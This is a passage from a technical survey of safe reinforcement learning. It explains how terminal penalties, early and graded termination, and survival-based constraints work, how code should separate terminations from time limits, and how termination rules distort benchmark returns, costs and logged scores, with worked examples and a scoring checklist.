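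The optimal policy does not have this problem, because an agent that reaches the goal at step 20 receives 30 points for that step and for each of the remaining 12, for a return of 388. But an agent that has never reached the goal has no data about those points. Sun and colleagues set r_e to −10 in the maze, so stepping into lava at step 5 scores −10.5, which is worse than the −3.2 for standing still. Any r_e below −3.1 would make standing still the better choice, because even a violation at step 1 would score less than −3.2.

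Adding a constant to the reward at every step also works. If all episodes have the same length, the constant raises every return equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. If a violation ends the episode, the agent receives more total reward the longer it survives. In the maze, adding 0.2 per step changes a return of −0.5 to 0.5 and a return of −3.2 to 3.2.

Many simulated walking tasks include a reward for each step the agent survives, known as an alive bonus. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed it from their tasks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* so that the reward would not implicitly include the safety objective. If a benchmark keeps the bonus, methods that ignore cost are likely to behave more safely, but their agents may also move less. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues report in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that PPO agents trained without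 discounting on Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to stay in place and collect the bonus.

A positive constant causes a different problem when success also ends the episode. The robot crossing the room loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 at the door. If 0.2 is added to the reward at every step, reaching the door at step 30 returns 13 and waiting until step 100 to reach it returns 20, so the robot learns to wait. A terminal penalty avoids this problem because it applies only to violations. The maze avoids it by letting the episode continue at the goal and rewarding the agent for staying there.

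### How large the penalty must be

In a random environment, the penalty has to outweigh a gamble that usually succeeds. Let G be the amount by which a risky policy's average return exceeds that of the best safe policy before any penalty, and let p be its probability of a violation. A penalty of K lowers the risky policy's average by pK, so the safe policy is better only if

$$G-pK<0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad K>\frac{G}{p}.$$

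For the robot crossing the room, the short route averages 7 − 7.5p when a slide at step 5 ends the episode, and the detour returns 5. At p = 0.1, the short route's advantage G is 1.25, so the penalty must exceed G/p = 12.5 to rule that route out. The penalty must exceed about 193 at p = 0.01 and about 1,993 at p = 0.001. Because the required penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, no single value is large enough for every p.

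Large penalties are also hard to learn from. At p = 0.001, about 90% of batches of 100 crossings contain no slide, and in those batches the short route looks better by 2 points. A batch with one slide and a penalty of 2,000 has an average return of about −13. A policy update based on a single batch will often move the policy in the wrong direction, so the learning algorithm has to combine information from many batches.

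If the agent can make the risk as small as it likes, no finite penalty enforces a hard constraint, and the size of the penalty only determines how much risk the agent should accept. Suppose the robot can keep further from the edge, and each extra step of detour reduces the return by 0.1 and halves the probability of a slide, starting from 10%. If a slide reduces the return by 100 in total, the robot should add six steps, which leaves a probability of 0.16%, because a seventh step would lower the expected return. If a slide reduces the return by 1,000, the robot should add nine steps, which leaves a probability of 0.02%.

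When an environment has no perfectly safe policy, the sensible aim is to minimise the probability of a violation. *ROSARL* (2023) proves that optimal policies do this if the reward at unsafe terminal states is below a certain threshold, and that some optimal policies do not if it is above. The threshold depends on the environment's diameter, roughly the number of steps an episode can take, and on its controllability, roughly how much the agent's choices affect the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Low controllability requires a harsher penalty for much the same reason that a small p does. In a random walk along a chain of states, a penalty based on only one of the two quantities did not always produce the safest policy.

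Thomas and colleagues derive a bound from how quickly danger becomes visible. They use the term irrecoverable for the hopeless states described earlier, from which a violation is unavoidable, and assume that it follows within H* steps. After a violation, the agent stays in an absorbing state and pays C at every step for ever, with discounting. An action that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state can earn at most r_max for H* steps before the payments begin, while a safe action earns at least r_min for ever. Both totals share a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which cancels, so safe actions are better if

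$$(1-\gamma^{H^*})\,r_{\max}-\gamma^{H^*}C<r_{\min},
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

The earlier robot, which needed 25 cm to stop from 1 metre per second, takes half a second to stop, or 10 steps at 20 steps per second. With H* = 10, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −0.1 and 1, C must exceed 0.22. A penalty of C at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), or about 22. If the violation came 100 steps after the mistake that caused it, the equivalent single penalty would be about 200. A designer can therefore use a smaller penalty when violations soon follow the mistakes that cause them.

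This bound also assumes deterministic dynamics. An appendix outlines a version for random environments, where the goal is to choose actions whose lowest achievable probability of a violation is below p. It assumes that every other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. One of its conditions is

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^{H})-(1-p)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^{H}-p},$$

which makes sense only if qγ^H is greater than p. Thomas and colleagues remark that q cannot exceed p, and in that case no penalty meets the condition. The formula is useful only if there is a gap between nearly safe actions and clearly dangerous ones. With p = 0.01, H = 10 and the same rewards, C must exceed 1.5 if dangerous actions fail at least half the time, but 30 if they may fail only 5% of the time. As single penalties, these are about 150 and 3,000.

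Thomas and colleagues combined their penalty with a learned model of the environment, which let the agent practise on imagined mistakes. On four simulated walking robots, with five seeds per method, the combined method's returns were similar to or better than those of several safe methods without such a model, with a fraction of their training violations. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed the growth of reward. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues lowered r_e in three navigation tasks, costs and returns both fell slightly. A designer should therefore try several penalties and record violation-free episodes and return for each, since an excessive penalty can make standing still the easiest policy to learn.

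### The maze experiment

The maze is a 16 by 16 square. The agent starts in the centre, observes only its coordinates, and moves by at most 1 in each direction per step. The goal is in the middle of the right edge, and lava blocks more of the way at harder levels. Sun and colleagues trained their method with TD3, an algorithm that handles continuous actions and reuses old experience. They added a small recurrent network that summarises the last few steps and called the combination Context TD3.

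| Method | Successful runs, easy maze | Successful runs, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination with Context TD3 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| CPO | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| TD3 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Early termination does not account for all of this large gap, because the winning method also had the recurrent network and could reuse experience that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian discard after each update. The result is good evidence that the combination works, but weaker evidence that termination beats a cost limit when everything else is equal.

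Sun and colleagues added the network because of a problem they call limited state visitation. An agent that acts at random near lava soon ends its episode, so it mostly sees states close to the start and collects little data from the places where it most needs to learn. If random actions have a 10% chance of a violation at each step, 43% of episodes last the eight steps needed to reach the goal in a straight line, and 3% last all 32 steps.

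The recurrent network helped the policy generalise from the few states it had seen, and it greatly improved results when every episode started in the centre. Random starting positions address the lack of varied experience more directly, because the agent sees distant parts of the maze without having to reach them. A benchmark can offer random starts in training and keep fixed starts for testing, as long as every method has the same option.

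Narrow exploration can also be useful. Sun and colleagues trained simulated robots to hop and walk, and both TD3 and Context TD3 learned only with early termination. Data from a fallen robot does not help it learn to walk. In the maze, by contrast, the states that termination cuts off may lie on the way to the goal.

Termination can even help with soft constraints. Sun and colleagues ended every training episode at its first cost on two Safety Gym tasks, with cost limits of 25 and 50, and on an apple-collecting task with a limit of 0.1, and still obtained the best combination of high reward and low cost. They also explain that this approach must fail if a ring of costly ground surrounds the start and the limit allows one crossing, because an agent whose episodes end at the ring never learns what to do outside it.

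### Termination by degrees

A robot with dozens of constraints may violate at least one of them at almost every step early in training. If it has 60 constraints and an independent 5% chance of violating each one at a given step, only 4.6% of steps will have no violations. Terminating on any violation would then end nearly every episode almost immediately.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, replace the certain end of an episode with a probability δ that depends on the size of the violation:

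$$\delta=\max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\right).$$

Here c_i⁺ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, and c_i^max is a moving average of the largest excess in recent batches of training data. The clip keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and p_i^max is the highest termination probability that constraint i can cause. Suppose a motor with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres applies 3.6, c_i^max is 2.4 and p_i^max is 0.25. Then the termination probability δ is 0.25 × 0.6/2.4 = 0.0625.

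The simulator keeps running after a violation. The algorithm multiplies the reward at that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ, which has the same average effect as ending the episode with probability δ. If the motor exceeds its limit by the same amount for ten steps, later rewards count for 52% of their normal value. The agent still collects data after a violation, so it can learn to recover, and smaller violations reduce its reward less. The method requires positive rewards, because multiplying negative rewards by 1 − δ would bring them closer to zero and so encourage violations.

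Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. They set p^max to 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, averaged over four seeds, the robot received a reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time. With a competing constrained method, it received 593 and exceeded them 8% of the time. It received zero reward with a version modelled on the early-terminated MDP and with one that set p^max to 1 for every constraint. They suggest that the robot always broke some constraint at first and so received no useful feedback.

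A constraint with p^max = 1 is called hard, but a small violation of it rarely ends the episode. If a foot strikes the ground with 55 newtons against a limit of 50, and the largest recent excess is 50 newtons, the termination probability δ is only 0.1. The scale c^max also changes as the agent improves, so the same violation has different consequences at different times and for different methods. This is acceptable in a training algorithm but not in a benchmark's rules. A benchmark can keep strict termination for its test episodes and let each method use milder consequences in training.

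A spacecraft experiment revealed another problem with the moving scale. In *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling*, Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated craft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, press two arms against it and stop its rotation. The craft should move no faster than 0.01 metres per second during capture, but it has to move at about 0.1 during the approach. If the same limit applied throughout, the approach would exceed it by 0.09, and that excess would set the scale. A dangerous excess of 0.01 during capture would then give a δ of 0.25 × 0.01/0.09, or about 0.03.

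The constraint was split into two limits. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applied, while a strict limit of 0.01 applied only during contact and had its own scale. With p^max raised to 0.5 for the strict limit, the same drift gave a δ of about 0.5. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. A policy trained with a single limit that tightened on contact but kept one scale succeeded in 23.8%.

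Body collision was the only constraint with p^max = 1 and the only one whose violation ended an episode. No collision occurred in the 1,000 trials, but the craft exceeded its limit on contact force in 0.27% of steps, or about four steps in an average 30-second trial. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues do not claim a worst-case guarantee. If the debris would break at the first excessive force, that limit would need strict termination too, at least in testing.

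### Survival as the constraint

Graded termination raises the question of which constrained problem the agent is actually solving. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, answer it by writing α = 1 − δ for the probability of continuing after a step. The value of taking action a in state s then satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\alpha(s,a)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\alpha(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

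A violation reduces both the current reward and the weight of all later rewards. In the experiments, the continuation probability α is exp(−λc), where c is the cost of the step. With λ = 0.2, the probability of continuing is 82% after one step with a cost of 1 and 37% after five such steps.

To find the constraint, they use discounting as a random stopping time T, where the chance of stopping at step t is (1 − γ)γ^t. Let B_T be 1 if the agent has survived every step up to T, and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

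$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[B_T\,r_T\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{P}(B_T=1)\ge\rho,$$

where ρ is the required probability of survival. Adding a constant η to every reward adds η times the survival probability to the objective. The constant therefore acts as the price in a Lagrangian method, which explains precisely why a positive reward shift makes agents more careful. In Safety Gymnasium, where rewards can be negative, Milosevic and colleagues added a fixed positive shift during training but reported the original rewards. Any benchmark that allows shifts needs the same practice, or a longer episode will earn a higher score simply for being longer.

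This survival probability differs from the chance of finishing an episode without a violation, because discounting gives late violations almost no weight. A violation with a small cost barely reduces α, even early in an episode.

Milosevic and colleagues state that their method gives no hard guarantee for individual states or actions. Across eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, one of their two algorithms achieved the best overall trade-off between reward and cost. In PointGoal, however, neither met the cost limit of 25 after a million training steps, and the one that met it after three million had an average cost of 23, which is reasonable under a soft constraint but far from zero violations.

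### Coding the end of an episode

A mistake in the learning code can remove the consequence that a designer chose. Most algorithms in this section estimate the value v(s) of a state s, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. After each step, they move the estimate for the old state towards a target built from the reward r and the estimated value of the new state s′. Using one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping.

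The target must leave out v(s′) at a termination but include it at a truncation. Pardo and colleagues write it as

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the environment terminates},\\ r+\gamma\,v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}.\end{cases}$$

The following targets are for a robot that earns 1 point per step, with γ = 0.99 and v(s′) = 100.

| What happens at the step | Target | Value |
|---|---|---|
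| Nothing unusual | r + γv(s′) | 100 |
| Time limit | r + γv(s′) | 100 |
| Violation, termination alone | r | 1 |
| Violation, penalty of 50 | r − 50 | −49 |
| Violation, graded with δ = 0.25 | (1 − δ)(r + γv(s′)) | 75 |

If the code treats a violation as a truncation, the learning target for that step includes the estimated value of the next state, v(s′). The target is then 100 instead of 1, and termination no longer deters the agent. The agent never sees what follows a violation, so nothing corrects the estimate of v(s′). The environment would still end episodes correctly, so a designer who checked only the environment would miss the error.

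Treating a time limit as a termination causes the opposite error. A good policy often reaches the time limit, and its last state then receives a target of 1, as if a violation had occurred there. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO agents without information about the remaining time often learned well at first and then stopped improving, because better agents reached the limit more often.

In their experiments, correct coding let a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learn to hop for at least a million steps. In a small grid world, the correction also made learning much faster and nearly removed the harm caused by a large replay buffer. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found significant gains from the same correction, especially for the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah robots, which reach the time limit more readily than others. It adds that researchers often don't document this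 detail, so two papers that both report PPO may have trained it on different targets.

When the time limit is a real part of the task, such as a delivery deadline, the agent should observe the remaining time, and a target of r at the deadline is correct. But a deadline also weakens termination as a deterrent, because an agent that violates a constraint just before it loses little future reward. With the remaining time as an input, Pardo and colleagues' Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining extra distance from the fall.

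In another of their examples, a car waits in a queue one place from its exit, which is worth 1 point. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a collision, which ends the episode, with probability 0.1. With one step left, overtaking is better because its expected reward is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for staying. With two steps left, staying is better because it gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, while overtaking gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. To make the car stay in the queue on the last step as well, the penalty for a collision must exceed 0.3/0.1 = 3, which matches the G/p rule.

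A designer can check how the code handles terminations and time limits with a trivial environment that gives a reward of 1 per step, always shows the agent the same observation and never terminates. With γ = 0.99, the estimated value should settle at 100. If the code treats time limits as terminations, the value will settle near 91 with a limit of 1,000 steps and near 50 with a limit of 100. The designer can then make every episode end in a violation at its first step. The value should now be 1, and a result near 100 means that the code is ignoring the termination.

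## How termination changes the measured return

The rule for what happens at a violation affects both what an agent learns and how a trained agent scores. Suppose a designer freezes a trained policy and runs it for many test episodes. The agent behaves the same under every rule until the first violation in each episode, but its average return could be 1,000, 632 or 368, depending only on how the benchmark treats the violation.

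### One policy under three rules

Suppose the agent earns r points at every step, an episode lasts at most H steps, and each step has a probability p of a violation, whatever happened before. If the benchmark only records violations and lets the episode continue, every episode returns rH.

Under termination, the agent reaches step t only if the previous t − 1 steps were all clean, which has a probability of (1 − p)^(t−1). Adding up the expected reward from each step gives

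$$r\sum_{t=1}^{H}(1-p)^{t-1}=\frac{r\,\big(1-(1-p)^H\big)}{p}.$$

In this formula, the agent still earns r at the violating step. If the benchmark withholds that reward, as in the hard version of PointGoal1, the result is multiplied by 1 − p, which rarely matters.

A third rule assigns a return of zero to every episode with a violation. Only episodes without one then contribute, so the average return is rH(1 − p)^H. Wagner and colleagues report this average as the "safe reward", and Tomilin and colleagues describe a similar rule for HASARD games that end at a violation.

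With H = 1,000, the three rules give these average returns:

| Agent | Clean episodes | No termination | Termination | Failures count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, p = 0.01 | 0.004% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.04 |
| r = 1, p = 0.001 | 37% | 1,000 | 632 | 368 |
| r = 1, p = 0.0001 | 90% | 1,000 | 952 | 905 |
| r = 0.5, p = 0 | 100% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

For the agent with p = 0.001, the gap between 632 and 368 consists of points earned in episodes that later failed, which return 418 on average. When violations are rare, they occur about halfway through an episode on average, so each failure loses about half an episode's reward under termination and all of it under the zero rule. The agent with p = 0.0001 therefore loses 48 points under termination and 95 under the zero rule.

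The last agent in the table is slow but never commits a violation, so it scores 500 under both rules. The agent with p = 0.001 scores 632 under termination and 368 when failures count as zero, so it outscores the slow agent only under termination. In general, a fast agent with r = 1 outscores the slow agent under termination if it finishes more than about 20% of its episodes without a violation. When failures count as zero, it has to finish more than 50%.

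Under a hard constraint, only the careful agent is acceptable. But the agent with p = 0.0001 scores higher under all three rules, despite violating the constraint in one episode out of ten. Counting failures as zero penalizes violations more heavily, but a fast enough agent can still outscore the careful one. To rank safe agents above unsafe ones, a benchmark has to evaluate violations separately from return.

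The time limit also affects the ranking. As H grows, the return of the agent with p = 0.001 levels off near r/p under termination, while the careful agent's return keeps rising. With a limit of 2,000 steps instead of 1,000, the first agent averages 865 and the careful agent 1,000, so their order under termination reverses. Their returns are equal at about 1,600 steps. Two benchmarks with the same robot, hazards and reward can rank the agents differently if one has a longer time limit.

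### Separating speed from survival

A return of 500 under termination could come from an agent that earns 0.5 per step and always survives, or from one that earns 1 per step and survives for 500 steps on average. The average return is the product of two numbers that a benchmark can report alongside it:

$$\text{average return}=\text{average episode length}\times\frac{\text{total reward}}{\text{total steps}}.$$

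When average return is split into average episode length times reward per step, the reward per step has to be total reward divided by total steps over all test episodes. Averaging each episode's reward per step gives a different number. Suppose one episode earns 20 points in 100 steps and another earns 1,000 points in 1,000 steps. The average return is 510 and the average length is 550, so the reward per step is 0.93. The average of the two episodes' rates is 0.6, because it gives the short episode as much weight as the long one.

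Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, report session length and reward per recommendation for a simulated video recommender. A session ends after 30 recommendations, or earlier if the videos become too repetitive for the user. The basic agent averaged 8.1 recommendations per session and a reward of 0.467 per recommendation, for a return of about 3.8. A filter that compared each candidate with the last five videos raised the length to 12.3 and the reward per recommendation to 0.546, for a return of 6.7. A second filter, which used the whole history, reached all 30 recommendations and a return of 13.2, but its reward per recommendation was 0.442, 5% below the basic agent's. As Corcoll and colleagues point out, the higher return came from longer sessions, not better recommendations.

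Some walking tasks, such as Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, end when the robot falls. Sun and colleagues call the rule against falling a loose constraint, because the best policy would stay upright anyway. Termination therefore doesn't change the best policy's return, but it lowers the return of every policy that sometimes falls. So a gain in return during training may come from faster walking, fewer falls or both.

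Agents with the same average episode length can finish different fractions of their episodes cleanly, so a benchmark should also count clean episodes. An agent with p = 0.001 has an average length of 632 steps and finishes 37% of its episodes cleanly. Another agent might fail at the first step in 37% of episodes and complete the other 63%, which also gives an average of 632. Length is even harder to interpret if success ends the episode, as when the robot crossing the room reaches the door. A short episode may then be a quick success or an early violation, so the benchmark should report lengths separately for each reason an episode ended.

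### When the reward arrives

The formula for termination applies when the reward is the same at every step. If the reward at step t is r_t, the average return becomes the sum of r_t(1 − p)^(t−1), so later rewards count for less. The following agents all have p = 0.001 and would each earn 1,000 points in a full 1,000-step episode.

| When the agent earns its 1,000 points | Average return under termination | Reward per step under termination |
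|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the first 100 steps | 952 | 1.51 |
| Evenly over the whole episode | 632 | 1.00 |
| All at the last step | 368 | 0.58 |

When failures count as zero, all three agents score 368, because the score depends only on the return of an episode without violations and the chance of having one. Under termination, the agent that earns its points early loses only 5% of its return, even though it violates the constraint in 63% of episodes. The same problem occurs in a game that scatters easy items around the starting position, and in Precipice Plunge under HASARD's hard rule, where an agent that leaps into the cave collects some reward for depth before the fall ends the episode.

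Reward per step also varies in this table, although all three agents would average 1 point per step over a full episode. Termination removes more late steps than early ones, so the remaining data over-represents the start of the task. A benchmark with uneven rewards can correct for this by also reporting reward per step for episodes without violations.

If reaching a goal ends the episode, a faster robot has fewer steps in which to violate a constraint. It is therefore safer, provided that its speed does not raise p, the probability of a violation at each step. With p = 0.001, a robot that needs 300 steps to reach a goal worth 1,000 points gets there 74% of the time, for an average return of 741. A robot that needs 600 steps gets there 55% of the time.

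A survival bonus has a larger effect. If the agent receives b extra points at every step, its average return rises by b times its average episode length. Suppose one agent earns 0.5 points per step for the task at p = 0.001, and a second agent stands still and never fails. Under termination, the first averages 316 points and the second averages 0. With a bonus of 1 point per step, the first averages 948 and the second averages 1,000, so the motionless agent scores higher.

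A survival bonus may be built into the reward. Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles to walk, using the reward 1 − f, where f measures effort. The constant 1 acts as a survival bonus, like the reward shift described earlier. If a fall simply ended the episode, the return would equal the number of steps survived minus the total effort. Over 1,000 steps, a walker with f = 0.3 that never fell would score 700. A walker with f = 0.1 and a chance p = 0.001 of falling at each step would score 569 on average, but it would score 900 if falls didn't end the episode. Someone who read the return as a measure of efficient walking would therefore rank the two walkers differently depending on whether falls ended the episode.

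Environments also differ in the reward they give at the terminating step. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains robots with a separate recovery policy, lists three cases. The Ant robot receives its usual survival bonus of 1 even at the step where it fails, minus penalties for movement and contact. Go1, a four-legged robot, receives no reward at that step, and HalfCheetah receives an extra −1. These differences are negligible in an episode of 600 steps, but if the Ant fails on its fifth step, the last bonus is a fifth of its total survival bonus.

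As in the lava maze, ending early raises the score when rewards are negative. If the reward is −1 per step, an agent with p = 0.01 averages −100 under termination, while an agent that never fails averages −1,000. *Implicit assumption that episodes only finish once max_ep_steps is reached*, a bug report for one training framework, describes how software that keeps the model with the best average reward may keep the one that fails fastest. According to the report, selecting by success rate would help in some tasks but harm those where an agent is supposed to succeed many times in one episode.

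The zero rule has the same weakness, since zero is a good score when clean episodes have negative returns. In a task where a robot pushes a box, Wagner and colleagues found that C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, had an average return of −1.7 but a safe reward of −1.4, so its failures improved its score. A benchmark can avoid this by giving failed episodes the lowest possible return, which is −1,000 in the example above.

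### Why costs from the two versions cannot be compared

If each violation has a cost of 1, an agent that violates the constraint with probability p at each step has an average cost of pH over an episode of H steps without termination. With termination, an episode contains at most one violation, so the average cost is 1 − (1 − p)^H. For H = 1,000, agents with p = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 have average costs of 10, 1 and 0.1 without termination, and 1.00, 0.63 and 0.095 with it. The first agent is ten times as likely as the second to violate the constraint at each step, but with termination its average cost is only 1.6 times as high.

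The cap hides even larger differences when violations last for many steps. In the CRAX paper, Tomilin and colleagues plot one episode each for PPO and CRPO, a method that switches to reducing cost whenever the estimated cost is over the limit. The robot's task is to circle a point without leaving a bounded area. It stayed outside the boundary for the whole episode under PPO, but under CRPO it stayed inside and only briefly grazed one hazard. The two costs differ greatly because CRAX does not end the episode at a violation. If it did, and each violation had a cost of 1, both episodes would have a cost of 1.

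No formula converts average cost with termination into average cost without it. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden zone in 10% of episodes, and each step there adds a cost of 1. With termination, its average cost is 0.1 however long it would have stayed. Without termination, its average cost is 1 if it stays for ten steps and 50 if it stays for 500. Milosevic and colleagues prove a similar result for their softer form of termination. Even in a problem with two states and two actions, the survival statistic can stay fixed while the cumulative cost grows without limit.

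If average cost falls after a benchmark introduces termination, that is therefore not evidence of safer behaviour. PPO's average cost in Precipice Plunge was 476 in the soft version and 10 in the hard one, yet in the hard version its agent still leapt and took damage. *SafeExplorer* assigns a cost of 1 to each episode that ends in an unhealthy state and 0 to each that reaches the time limit, so an average cost of 0.3 means that 30% of episodes fail. A reader used to the Safety Gym limit of 25 might mistake 0.3 for an excellent score.

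Dividing violations by steps instead of episodes makes the terminating and non-terminating versions comparable in the simplest case, where each violation lasts one step and violations occur at a constant rate. If the probability of a violation at each step is p = 0.01, for example, both versions average 10 violations per 1,000 steps. When violations last longer, the non-terminating version counts every unsafe step, while the terminating version counts only the first.

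The best remedy is to run the test episodes without termination and record the step of the first violation. Because the policy is fixed, a designer can then calculate its return and cost under any of the three rules from the same recordings, by cutting each episode at that step or setting its return to zero. Results without termination can't be recovered from terminated episodes, because those don't record what would have followed. This method requires a simulator that can continue sensibly after a violation. If the agent was trained with termination, its results without termination also need careful interpretation, because it has never practised the situations that follow a violation.

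### Failures reach the log first

Training software usually runs many copies of an environment in parallel and logs the return of each episode when it finishes. When a violation ends the episode, the first episodes to finish are those that violated a constraint, so their returns are logged first.

Suppose 20 copies start together with a policy that has r = 1 and p = 0.001, and each failed copy immediately begins a new episode. A clean episode takes 1,000 steps, so none can have finished after 200. The log will contain about four episodes, all failures, with an average return of about 94. The policy's true average return is 632, and 37% of its episodes are clean. A policy that never fails would have no episodes in the log after 200 steps.

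*L5 Collector*, a tutorial for the Tianshou software library, shows both outcomes. In one version, four copies of CartPole, a game of balancing a pole for 1 point per step, run for 52 steps in total, or 13 each. The log lists four episodes with returns of 10, 10, 12 and 12, and no agent could have scored above 13. In another version, none of the copies finishes an episode in the 52 steps, so there is no return to report.

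The error can also affect a final test. *Evaluation*, a page in the Syllabus library's documentation, warns against running parallel environments and saving the first 10 results, since this favours short episodes, which probably have lower returns. With the same 20 copies and p = 0.001, the first ten episodes to finish are all failures in more than 99% of tests, so the recorded share of clean episodes is zero. The average return of those ten episodes is about 240 instead of 632.

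Longer collection windows reduce the bias but do not remove it if every copy restarts at the beginning of each window. Wagner and colleagues collect 20,000 steps from 20 copies between policy updates, or 1,000 steps per copy. If every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, each copy finishes one and the log is accurate. If a benchmark with termination used the same window and restarted every copy, about 27% of the logged episodes for the policy with p = 0.001 would be clean instead of 37%, and the average return would be about 538 instead of 632. The log would leave out episodes still running when the window closed, which tend to be long.

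The evaluation function described in Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* avoids the bias in a final test by dividing the test episodes among the copies of the environment in advance. In a test of 100 episodes on 20 copies, only the first five episodes from each copy count, regardless of how quickly each copy finishes. The function can also report the length and return of every episode, which is enough to calculate the two factors described earlier.

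Its documentation warns that if a wrapper (a layer of code that modifies an environment) scales rewards or ends episodes early, the reported scores will reflect those changes unless a recorder sits underneath it. The recorder belongs underneath a wrapper that exists only to help training. If the wrapper contains the benchmark's own termination rule, the recorder has to sit outside it, or it will measure a different task.

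Another problem with averaging over recent episodes during training is that the period covered depends on how long episodes last. Forum answers about RLlib, another training library, describe two versions of its average reward. According to *Constant episode_reward_mean over training, even setting horizon parameter*, the average covers the last 100 finished episodes and stays unchanged if no new one finishes. According to *Meaning of episode_reward_mean*, with PPO it covers the episodes that finished while the software collected the latest batch, and is empty if there were none.

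If a training log averages return over the last 100 episodes, an agent that fails after 100 steps on average is scored on its last 10,000 steps. Once it survives for 1,000 steps, it is scored on its last 100,000, many of them from older and worse versions of the policy. The logged score therefore changes quickly when an agent becomes less safe and slowly when it becomes safer. CRAX avoids this problem in its final scores by running separate test episodes with the finished policy.

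### A checklist for the scoring rule

A benchmark can state its whole scoring rule in a short table. The right-hand column is filled in for the hard version of PointGoal1.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Time limit | 1,000 steps |
| Events that end an episode | First violation or time limit; reaching a goal does not |
| Reward earned before a violation | Kept in the average return; a second average counts failed episodes as zero |
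| Lowest possible return | Below zero, so failed episodes receive that minimum instead of zero if clean returns are often negative |
| Reward at the violating step | None |
| Terminal penalty | None; any penalty used in training is left out of the reported return |
| Constant reward per step | None; any constant added for training is also left out |
| Cost | 1 at the first violation, so at most 1 per episode |
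| Figures reported with the return | Average length, total reward divided by total steps, number of episodes ending for each reason |
| Source of the episodes | Separate test of the frozen policy, not the training log |
| Parallel copies | 20 copies, each running five complete episodes |
| Position of the recorder | Outside the termination rule, inside any wrapper used only for training |

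## Choosing measures of safety and performance

Testing a frozen policy yields a return and a cost for each episode, and a benchmark has to reduce hundreds of these pairs to a few numbers. The choice of measures matters because two reasonable ones can rank the same policies in opposite orders.

### Six measures from five episodes

Suppose a robot that drives to goals among hazards runs five test episodes of 1,000 steps each. Episodes continue after a violation, and each unsafe step has a cost of 1.

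| Episode | Return | Total cost | First violation | Deepest intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | None | 0 cm |
| 2 | 18 | 0 | None | 0 cm |
| 3 | 25 | 4 | Step 700 | 3 cm |
| 4 | 22 | 0 | None | 0 cm |
| 5 | 30 | 46 | Step 150 | 20 cm |

For episode i of N, let R_i be the return, C_i the total cost and m_i the deepest intrusion. Let F_i be the step of the first violation, or the time limit if there is none. The indicator 1[C_i = 0] equals 1 for a clean episode and 0 for any other. Wagner and colleagues define two of the measures as

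$$\text{safety probability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[C_i=0],\qquad \text{safe reward}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i=0].$$

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | How much unsafe behaviour is there per episode? | Mean of C_i | 10 |
| Safety probability | How often is an episode clean? | Clean episodes / N | 0.6 |
| Safe reward | How much return comes from clean episodes, per episode attempted? | Sum of clean returns / N | 12 |
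| Return on clean episodes | How much does the robot earn when it commits no violation? | Sum of clean returns / clean episodes | 20 |
| Time to first violation | How long does the robot stay safe? | Mean of F_i | 770 steps |
| Largest violation | How bad is the worst case? | Maximum of m_i | 20 cm |

The policy's average return is 23, higher than its return on episodes without violations, because the robot collected the most reward when it drove through hazards. The policy easily meets a cost limit of 25, even though two of its five episodes contain a violation.

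### Average cost and the worst tenth

Average cost is the right measure if harm adds up, as wear on a motor does. But it can hide a few terrible episodes, as in the earlier CPO example. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes is within the cost limit. They tested nine combinations of method and task in Safety-Gymnasium navigation, and none was tail-safe. The average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

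The worst-tenth measure is of little use under a hard constraint. When the first violation ends the episode, each episode has a cost of 0 or 1. The worst tenth of episodes then averages 0.5 if 5% of all episodes fail and 1 if 10% or more fail, so a policy that fails in 10% of episodes gets the same score as one that fails in 90%.

### Safety probability

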